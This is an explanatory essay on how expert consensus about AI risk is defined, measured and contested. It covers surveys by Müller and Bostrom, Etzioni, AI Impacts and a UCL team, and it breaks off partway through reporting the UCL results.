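# Claims of expert consensus about AI: how they are made, disputed and used

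## What expert consensus means and how it is measured

Expert consensus is broad agreement among the people who know a subject best. Courts, governments and journalists rely on it when they cannot weigh the evidence for themselves, and public arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) are full of consensus claims: statements that the relevant experts agree, or mostly agree, on something. The median AI researcher gives a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only 3 per cent of AI researchers name existential risk, the danger of such an outcome, as their greatest worry about AI, according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

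The same researcher could agree with both findings, by giving extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still worrying more about fake news. Neither finding is a consensus like the one among doctors that HIV causes AIDS. People use the word "consensus" for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of the word

Most people probably take expert consensus to mean near-unanimity, as in the famous 97 per cent figure for climate scientists. Philosophers disagree about how much dissent a consensus can include. Aviezer Tucker allows none among experts. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, doubts that any wide agreement in the history of science has ever been complete. Even if each of a hundred scientists has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 per cent, while the chance that more than ninety do is about 97 per cent. Miller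 therefore asks whether universities teach the view as fact, whether researchers build on it, and whether dissenters are marginal.

A majority is weaker, and there is no agreed threshold for calling it a consensus. Thresholds vary in medicine, for example, where doctors often draw up treatment advice through Delphi studies, which are surveys in rounds that let experts see the group's answers and revise their own. *Management of B-cell lineage acute lymphoblastic leukemia* sets "high" consensus at 80 per cent agreement and counts anything under 60 per cent as no consensus. *Diagnosis, Treatment and Long-Term Management of Vitamin B12 Deficiency in Adults* sets the threshold at 50 per cent, measured at the bottom of the margin of error.

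A group average does not require agreement, because anyone can compute one even when no two people gave the same answer.

Finally, a group can express consensus by agreeing to put its name to a text. Miller, borrowing from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, thinks of scientific consensus in general as joint acceptance, in which members let a claim stand as the group's position and defend it in public, whatever each of them privately believes. The group's position can differ widely from its members' beliefs. Miller retells John Beatty's account of how leading American geneticists masked major disagreements about safe levels of exposure when they drafted a joint report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim radiation safety as their own subject, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

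### Ten researchers and three headlines

Averages need a worked example, since so many of the figures about AI are averages of one sort or another. Suppose ten researchers give these chances, in per cent, that AI will cause human extinction: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 90. The median, the midpoint of the line, is 5. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 15.3. Four of the ten say 10 or more. A journalist could write any of the following, and each would be true:

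- The typical AI researcher sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
- AI researchers on average put the chance of extinction at 15 per cent.
- Four in ten AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

The researcher who said 90 accounts for most of the gap between the median and the mean. Without that answer, the mean falls to 7 and the median stays at 5. But the median would also stay at 5 if the four most worried researchers had all said 99, so it can hide strong concern among part of the group. Which figure is better depends on whether one wants to know about the person in the middle or about the whole group, including its alarmed members.

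Real answers are distributed in much the same way as those in the example. On one version of the question, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave 10 per cent or more. The median is also easy to misreport. The news site Semafor reported that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat. In the example, only two of the ten researchers give 5 per cent as their answer, while six give 5 per cent *or more*, including one who says 90.

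### Surveys

The four main ways to find out what experts think are surveys, signed statements, assessment reports and forecasting panels. A survey can show how opinion varies across a whole field, including among people who would never sign a letter or speak to a reporter. But who is asked, who answers and how the questions are worded can bias the results.

Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which the pollster chooses whom to invite. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready list of AI researchers, so they built one from the author lists of papers on a preprint server. Practical limits also affect who is included. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, left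 out scientists in industry, partly because few of them have public email addresses. In a survey about AI, that choice would exclude many of the people who build the leading systems.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event answered almost the same extinction question that Grace and colleagues had used, and that the median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 per cent. The comparison is rough because the organisers had altered the wording slightly and more than two years had passed. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which surely explains a good part of the gap between their answers and those Grace and colleagues collected.

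A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answered, so it depends on what counts as an answer. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 sets of answers. These counts give response rates of 7.6, 5.3 and 4.3 per cent, and the team reports 7.6. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the rival Grace survey, puts the rate at 4 per cent in an *FAQ* defending its own survey.

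A low response rate does no harm if the people who stay silent think like the people who reply. If their opinions differ, the result is non-response bias, which can occur even when the rate is high. In the earlier example of ten researchers, suppose the two who said zero had found the topic silly and deleted the invitation. Eight out of ten would still have answered, a high rate for a poll, but the median would have risen to 7.5, the mean to 19.1, and the share saying 10 or more to a half. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague, so that fewer people would decide whether to reply based on the topic. These measures do not address every reason for not replying. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell ignored the invitation because she ignores most such emails. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she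 suggested that junior people with emptier inboxes are more likely to reply, which is plausible but still a guess.

Answers can also change when a pollster asks the same thing in different words, which is called the framing effect. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, while others gave the chance for years already chosen. The 50 per cent point came out 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. In an experiment they cite, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Those who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave far lower numbers.

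### Statements, reports and forecasts

A signed statement shows who endorsed a specific wording, whereas a survey reports anonymous percentages. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts that in May 2023 many of the best-known scientists in AI signed a sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority". This made it clear that some serious researchers take the danger seriously. But the signatures can't show what percentage of experts agree, because nobody knows how many read the sentence and declined to sign. The sentence also gives no probability of extinction, so a person who puts it at 1 per cent could sign as sincerely as a person who puts it at 90.

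An assessment report is a commissioned review in which a panel of experts states what the research supports and where its members disagree. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose procedure Bommasani (2025) describes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects among them for expertise and balance. The authors reach agreement through debate, without voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty using fixed terms tied to likelihoods. Governments then edit the summary line by line, and the scientists can veto changes.

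Such a report gives readers the evidence along with the opinions, which neither a survey nor a statement does. But its conclusions tend towards the middle. Critics of the IPCC complain that its authors agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes and so play down extreme ones. This matters for AI because experts disagree most about extreme risks. Bommasani also separates evidence synthesis, which means sorting out what the research shows, from consensus formation, which means getting scientists to a shared view. On that account, the International AI Safety Report, with its 96 experts, synthesises evidence, but no established body in AI works to form consensus.

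A forecasting panel is a fixed group that makes repeated numerical predictions so that they can be scored later. The scores build a track record, which AI researchers lack. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, as far as they know, and that subject experts have often forecast badly. Metaculus, a website open to anyone and so not a fixed panel, also scores its users' predictions. In March 2026 its users' mean estimate for the extinction or near-extinction of humanity by 2100 was 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated). But their scores come from questions that resolve within months or years. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, and a correct forecast of extinction never could be, because nobody would be left to score it.

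### Who counts as an expert

Anyone using these instruments must first decide who the experts are. On the effects of AI, at least five groups could count as experts: researchers who publish machine-learning papers, safety researchers, ethicists, forecasters, and staff at AI companies. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with the people who do that work without being able to do it oneself.

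Machine-learning authors have contributory expertise in building models, but whether those models will endanger humanity is a different subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many skilled AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so they may lack even interactional expertise in it. Safety researchers know those concepts well, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried about the danger, which is the Harvard problem again. Ethicists study the harms AI does now, but the six venues that Grace and colleagues drew on include no conference devoted to that work. Forecasters have scores for their past accuracy but often no special knowledge of AI. Company staff see new systems before anyone else, but they have a financial stake in them, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with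 a financial or political stake in the technology they assess.

An argument about what experts believe easily turns into an argument about who counts as an expert. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to draw a public line between real science and everything else, often to protect their authority or funding. The geneticists who wanted to keep physicists out in 1956 were doing this. Vickers and colleagues are wary of the phrase "true expert" because people have used it to shut important voices out of scientific debates, and because a small circle of specialists can become an echo chamber. They chose to survey widely, inviting 20,085 scientists in fields from physics to the health sciences to respond to the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of those invited, 6,807 responded. Such a broad survey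 suits a settled question like that one, but on an unsettled question it includes many people who have barely thought about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They asked about worries instead. The conflict between the 5 and the 3 per cent is therefore partly a disagreement about what AI researchers are experts in.

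### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds to the first's only if the second would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Disciples who repeat whatever their guru says fail this test, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much independence can matter. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If 100 of them copy the other one, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Miller notes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that it is hard to tell in practice when the theorem's conditions hold.

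The reliability of a consensus depends on more than the experts' independence, though. Scientists rely on one another's results and criticise one another's drafts, which makes them less independent but, one hopes, more often right. People with little in common can also arrive at the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Three separate pressures favoured this view: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were to blame, the accepted view in physiology was that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from a chronic illness than from a single course of antibiotics.

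Miller proposes that knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement when three conditions hold together. The parties share standards of evidence and a common way of describing the subject, varied lines of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and the parties are socially diverse. A thought experiment supports the demand for diversity. Suppose several different kinds of study all found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and we then learned that tobacco companies had paid for every one. The evidence would look the same, but the agreement would no longer be a good reason to accept the conclusion.

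Not everyone accepts the demand. Jacob Stegenga thinks that rigorous methods of weighing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity interferes with them. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, as Miller summarises her, bases the case for trusting the climate consensus on the theory itself: its inductive support, its successful predictions, its survival of attempts to refute it, the convergence of different kinds of evidence, and its power to explain. Miller's reply is hard to rebut. If those qualities are enough to justify belief, a theory that had them would deserve belief even if most scientists rejected it, and the consensus adds no further reason to believe it.

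Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI do poorly on Miller's conditions. The respondents have no common method for reaching a number, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most of them analyze the risk carefully. The sociologist Steve Fuller uses survey results as the standard case of "accidental" consensus, because respondents may understand the question differently and rewording it can change the outcome, as Grace and colleagues found with their dates. The respondents also disagree with one another and lack diversity, since only about one in ten of the researchers in the sampling frame were women.

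AI Impacts makes a more modest claim for the figures. However rough the numbers are, thousands of answers disprove the old assertion that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That seems right, even if the 5 per cent is inaccurate. Miller adds that when an agreement fails these conditions, the claim may still be true and the reasons for it good, but the number of people who agree is not further evidence for it. This caution applies to sceptics as much as to the worried.

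## The first disputes over what AI researchers believe, 2009 to 2016

AI researchers already disagreed about the dangers of their work in the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". The Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a poll of their own. By then, people on both sides were making claims about what the field as a whole believed, and the sceptics had been the first to do so.

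### A panel of sceptics

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on AI's long-term future. He told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that computer scientists would eventually have to make a statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He had in mind futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity", and the older idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design still more intelligent machines and quickly surpass human intelligence.

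AAAI lists 25 members of its panel on long-term AI futures, all prominent researchers. They talked by email and phone for several months, and most of them met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. That August the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and also about a singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One of the panel's subgroups suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

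This was joint acceptance, in Gilbert's sense. The chairs reported no vote and no probabilities, so readers can't tell how many members dissented. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. It is odd to plan a campaign saying that something is unlikely when it still needs to be defined. The panel also agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, which many of the worried people would have welcomed.

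The newspaper's headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", suggested something close to the opposite of the panel's view. The article reported that the researchers "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and worried more about criminals using AI, lost jobs and robots that could kill on their own.

### Müller and Bostrom ask for numbers

Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a lower bar than the "every task" standard that Grace and colleagues later used.

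The questionnaire asked for the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. It then told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average they gave 31 per cent to the two bad outcomes together. The four groups answered quite differently:

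| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
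| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised their survey as showing that experts put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in three. But 115 of the 170 responses came from two groups of people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who attend an AGI conference tend to believe that general intelligence is worth aiming for, and they were also the most likely to reply. The two technical groups, which gave the other 55 responses, put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five, which is lower but still worrying.

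Some people refused on principle to answer the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the first conference, called it biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied, and three of them then answered. On average, these three did not expect HLMI later than the earlier respondents did, so Müller and Bostrom found no evidence of this bias. They admitted that the sample was tiny, and the views of the other 25 remained unknown.

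Bostrom used the surveys in the first chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mainly to show when experts expected human-level AI. He was more careful with them than many who later quoted him. According to *Superintelligence reading group*, an online guide to the book, he warned of small samples, selection bias and unreliable opinions, and wrote that the surveys "do not let us draw any strong conclusion". He also thought that the median dates were too early. His argument for taking the danger seriously did not depend on those dates, because it concerned what superintelligent AI might do whenever it arrived.

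The security firm Sophos was less careful in a story on its news site, Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’* (2015), which reported that 18 per cent of experts held this belief. The figure is the average probability that respondents gave to an existential catastrophe if HLMI exists. It doesn't show how many experts see a threat, because the average would be the same if every one of them had answered 18 per cent.

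Sceptics were making sweeping claims too. Popular Science said that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that the critics kept changing their demands. By his account, they first said that only internet crackpots believed in the danger and then, after Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking spoke up, that no real expert in the field did.

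### Etzioni's counter-poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had been a member of Horvitz's panel, set out to show what the real experts thought. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, he objected that Bostrom had relied on groups such as a Greek professional association and had given neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions. The complaint about Greece is partly fair, although one of the two groups Etzioni named was a conference that was only held there. Müller and Bostrom's paper does give the response rates and the wording.

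Etzioni turned to the Fellows of AAAI, an honour for researchers who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more. In March 2016 the society emailed 193 of them on his behalf, and 80 replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. The email quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and then put a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records the answers:

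- In the next 10 years: 0 per cent
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent
- Never: 25 per cent

Etzioni added the last two together and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review published his article that September under a headline about threats to humanity. According to the subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is such a threat. The article itself was milder. Etzioni conceded that surveys have limited scientific value and counted the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI.

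### When, or how dangerous?

The magazine soon carried a reply by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had taken part in Etzioni's poll. Neither was neutral, since Russell had publicly warned about the risk and Dafoe was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but had reported the answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find himself among those who saw no threat. He and Dafoe wrote that the headline for the same data could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

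The wording of Etzioni's question supports his critics, because it does not mention harm. Of the four possible answers, only "never" rules out danger from superintelligence, and a quarter of the Fellows chose it. Those who chose "more than 25 years" might have expected a harmless machine or a catastrophe in 2045. That option also covers both 30 years and three centuries, though one Fellow commented that superintelligence would most likely take centuries. Asking "when" invites a single best guess, so a researcher who saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2041 could reasonably have chosen "more than 25 years". Most people would not ignore a 30 per cent chance of something that might go very badly.

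Dafoe and Russell went too far in calling the two surveys "entirely consistent". The dates in the surveys are consistent. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's sample gave even odds of HLMI by 2050 and even odds of superintelligence within another 30 years, so a typical one of them would have given Etzioni the same answer as most of the Fellows. But 25 per cent of the Fellows said "never", whereas only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. Perhaps this is because superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI. People who think the whole idea is nonsense may also have ignored Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, as Dreyfus did, but been willing to answer one question from their own society.

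Their main counter-evidence is also weaker than it looks. They noted that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But 29 people replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15, and an outcome that is "on balance bad" need not threaten humanity's existence.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who called Bostrom "the 'Donald Trump' of AI", and said that he and his critics still differed on many details. He did not defend his reading of the question. In an interview with Carmichael (2016), for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. This position is fairly close to Russell's, and much closer to it than to the headline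 on Etzioni's article.

### "No cause for concern"

In the same month as Etzioni's article, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). Its panel of 17, which included Etzioni, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" (quoted in KDnuggets' summary of the same title, 2016). The panel added that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intent of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

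The important word in the panel's sentence is "imminent". *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the panel examined eight areas of city life, such as transport and health care, and the year in the report's title was only 14 years away. Bostrom could have accepted the sentence. Russell agreed, in a press article reposted by the website gotcha!, that there was no imminent threat, but he questioned whether the report was too rosy overall. The press sometimes left out the qualification. The Digital Trends headline *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* made a judgement about the near future sound almost like a guarantee.

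These claims also reached the US government. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), compiled by an institute that researches the risks of superintelligent AI, reproduces what AAAI told the White House that summer: "Most AI researchers are skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'". The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in October by a committee of officials, claimed a "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away. A footnote to that sentence gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", although 2030 was only 14 years away. The officials also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey for its median date of 2040, without mentioning the 31 per cent. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent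 AI should have little effect on current policy.

### Whom they asked, and what

Each side had chosen people and questions that favoured its own view. Müller and Bostrom drew two-thirds of their responses from conferences where interest in general AI was high, and they had everyone, including those who thought HLMI impossible, assume it would exist before rating its effects. Etzioni polled the honoured members of a society whose panel had already expressed scepticism, and he asked only for a date. The Stanford panel looked no further than 2030. None of this implies bad faith, and Müller and Bostrom published the breakdown by group that shows the weakness of their average.

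The three sceptical statements were also less independent than they look. Etzioni contributed to all of them. Five of the 17 Stanford authors, including Etzioni, had served on the 2009 panel. Horvitz, who had convened that panel, started AI100, and he and his wife funded it, according to GeekWire. This overlap makes the statements weaker evidence than three from unconnected groups would be, for the reason Goldman gives about disciples and their guru.

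Nobody asked the AAAI Fellows how dangerous superintelligence would be. Grace and colleagues asked about both dates and consequences in their first survey, in 2016, but they surveyed a different group, researchers who had recently published conference papers. The closest evidence of senior researchers' views on the danger comes from the 29 most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. On average, they gave a 60 per cent chance that HLMI would turn out well for humanity and an 8 per cent chance that it would end in existential catastrophe, so either side could have quoted them.

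## Two surveys of AI researchers with opposite headlines

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. The 2023 round led to headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a larger group of researchers. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote a piece headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not".

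Each team has criticised the other's methods, but their results are compatible. The bigger reason to doubt both surveys is that the large majority of invited researchers never replied.

### How AI Impacts ran its survey

For the 2023 round, Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, and eight co-authors wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15 per cent. The earlier rounds covered only two of the six publication venues, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered in 2022. To get more replies, the team sent an announcement and many reminders, and paid about 2,000 people $50 each. The invitation described the survey's subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

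To fit in more questions, the team showed most questions to only a random 5 to 50 per cent of respondents, so nobody saw the whole questionnaire. A random subset should hold the same range of views as the whole group, within sampling error, but the design made the survey easy to misread. In 2022 only 149 people answered one of the direct questions about extinction and 162 the other, and some critics thought that a claim about the whole field rested on a handful of people. With 162 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which is imprecise but still useful. AI Impacts points out that in 2023, 95 per cent of respondents answered some version of the direct question.

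A different weakness of the 2022 round is that only 73 per cent of respondents finished the questionnaire, against 95 per cent in 2023. If people who were unconcerned about AI gave up sooner, the 2022 figures would overstate concern. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent between the two rounds, which is consistent with this explanation, but opinions may simply have changed.

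### Four questions about extinction

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in four ways. Each respondent received the question in the top row of the table and one of the other three.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming HLMI will exist, how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
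| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause this? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause this within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median was 5 per cent on the question about extinction from AI by any cause and 10 per cent on the question about control, but only four more respondents in every hundred gave at least 10 per cent on the second question. That was just enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The higher median is also odd, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Sampling error could account for such a small gap, but the difference between the medians is still weak evidence of greater concern.

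The means differ more. For the question in the top row, respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for the worst one was 9 per cent. The mean for one of the direct questions was 16.2 per cent. Perhaps people give fewer very high answers when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

A sceptic could write a reassuring headline from the same survey. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Forty-four per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research, and another 11 per cent said "almost entirely". Yet nearly half of the optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many respondents seem to think both that AI will probably turn out well and that it has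 a real chance of ending in disaster, so a headline that reports only one of these beliefs will mislead readers about the other.

Journalists also made the field sound more united than it was. In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". But in the survey, 70 per cent said that society should prioritize such research more than it does now, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

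### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey's most striking framing effect concerns dates. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which covers every *task*. Others said when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which the team calls full automation of labour. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They have been more than sixty years apart in every round:

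| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The team calculated these years from three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2080. It fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and took the year in which the average curve reached 50 per cent. So 2047 need not be the year by which half of the researchers expected HLMI.

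Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the obstacles. People may also picture physical work when they think of jobs, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to think about feasibility.

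VentureBeat used the earlier date in its headline, reporting a 50 per cent chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. A journalist who used the other question could have reported that full automation is most of a century away.

The extinction figures look steadier, and AI Impacts argues that they are robust because four different wordings gave similar medians. But all four wordings ask for a percentage, and none first shows respondents the odds of other rare events, the change that sharply lowered college graduates' estimates in the experiment Grace and colleagues cite. They reply that AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, whereas one might expect practice with rare events to lower them. This gives the figures some support, though people may think more about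 AI risk because they already find it likely.

### The critics and Katja Grace

Scientific American collected the main objections soon after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some had respondents assume that HLMI would be built, so that almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

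Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question in the top row of the table. The direct questions don't include that assumption, and a somewhat larger share of respondents gave at least 10 per cent in answer to them. His refusal is a bigger problem for the survey, because the absence of sceptics like him would push the figures up.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, and that such talk distracts from urgent problems. Grace replied that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Van Erven is largely right that the survey doesn't specify a mechanism, since even the question about control describes one only vaguely. But the survey did cover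 urgent problems. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, and 86 per cent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario.

Margaret Mitchell noted that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. The team's best reply is that opinions hardly differed between the two original venues and the four it added in 2023. But all six venues are technical, so this comparison doesn't show what ethicists would have said. Mitchell also suggested that junior researchers are more likely to reply, but this matters less because seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

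Other critics pointed to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has had support from several funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do as much good as possible and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something", and noted that she had written an essay on the counterarguments to AI extinction. In her FAQ she argues that she has little reason to please any particular funder because money for this kind of work is easy to find. Much of the money goes to respondents, to attract people who would otherwise not take part. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing a bias and then reintroduce it for the funders' sake.

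That is a good answer to the suspicion that the team rigged the sample, and anyone can check the analysis because the anonymised data are public. It is a weaker answer to doubts about the choice of questions. Funders who care about extinction pay for surveys about it, which is surely one reason the best-known figures on researchers' opinions concern extinction rather than, say, surveillance.

### One worry each

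O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL wanted to avoid predictions. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 they surveyed people who had published papers on AI, and included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people whose responses they analysed, 3,718 answered it. The researchers sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

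Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people, and ranked sixteenth. When researchers sort answers into about fifty categories, nearly all of them will be small. Even the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9, misinformation with 8.8 and the impact on jobs with 7.1.

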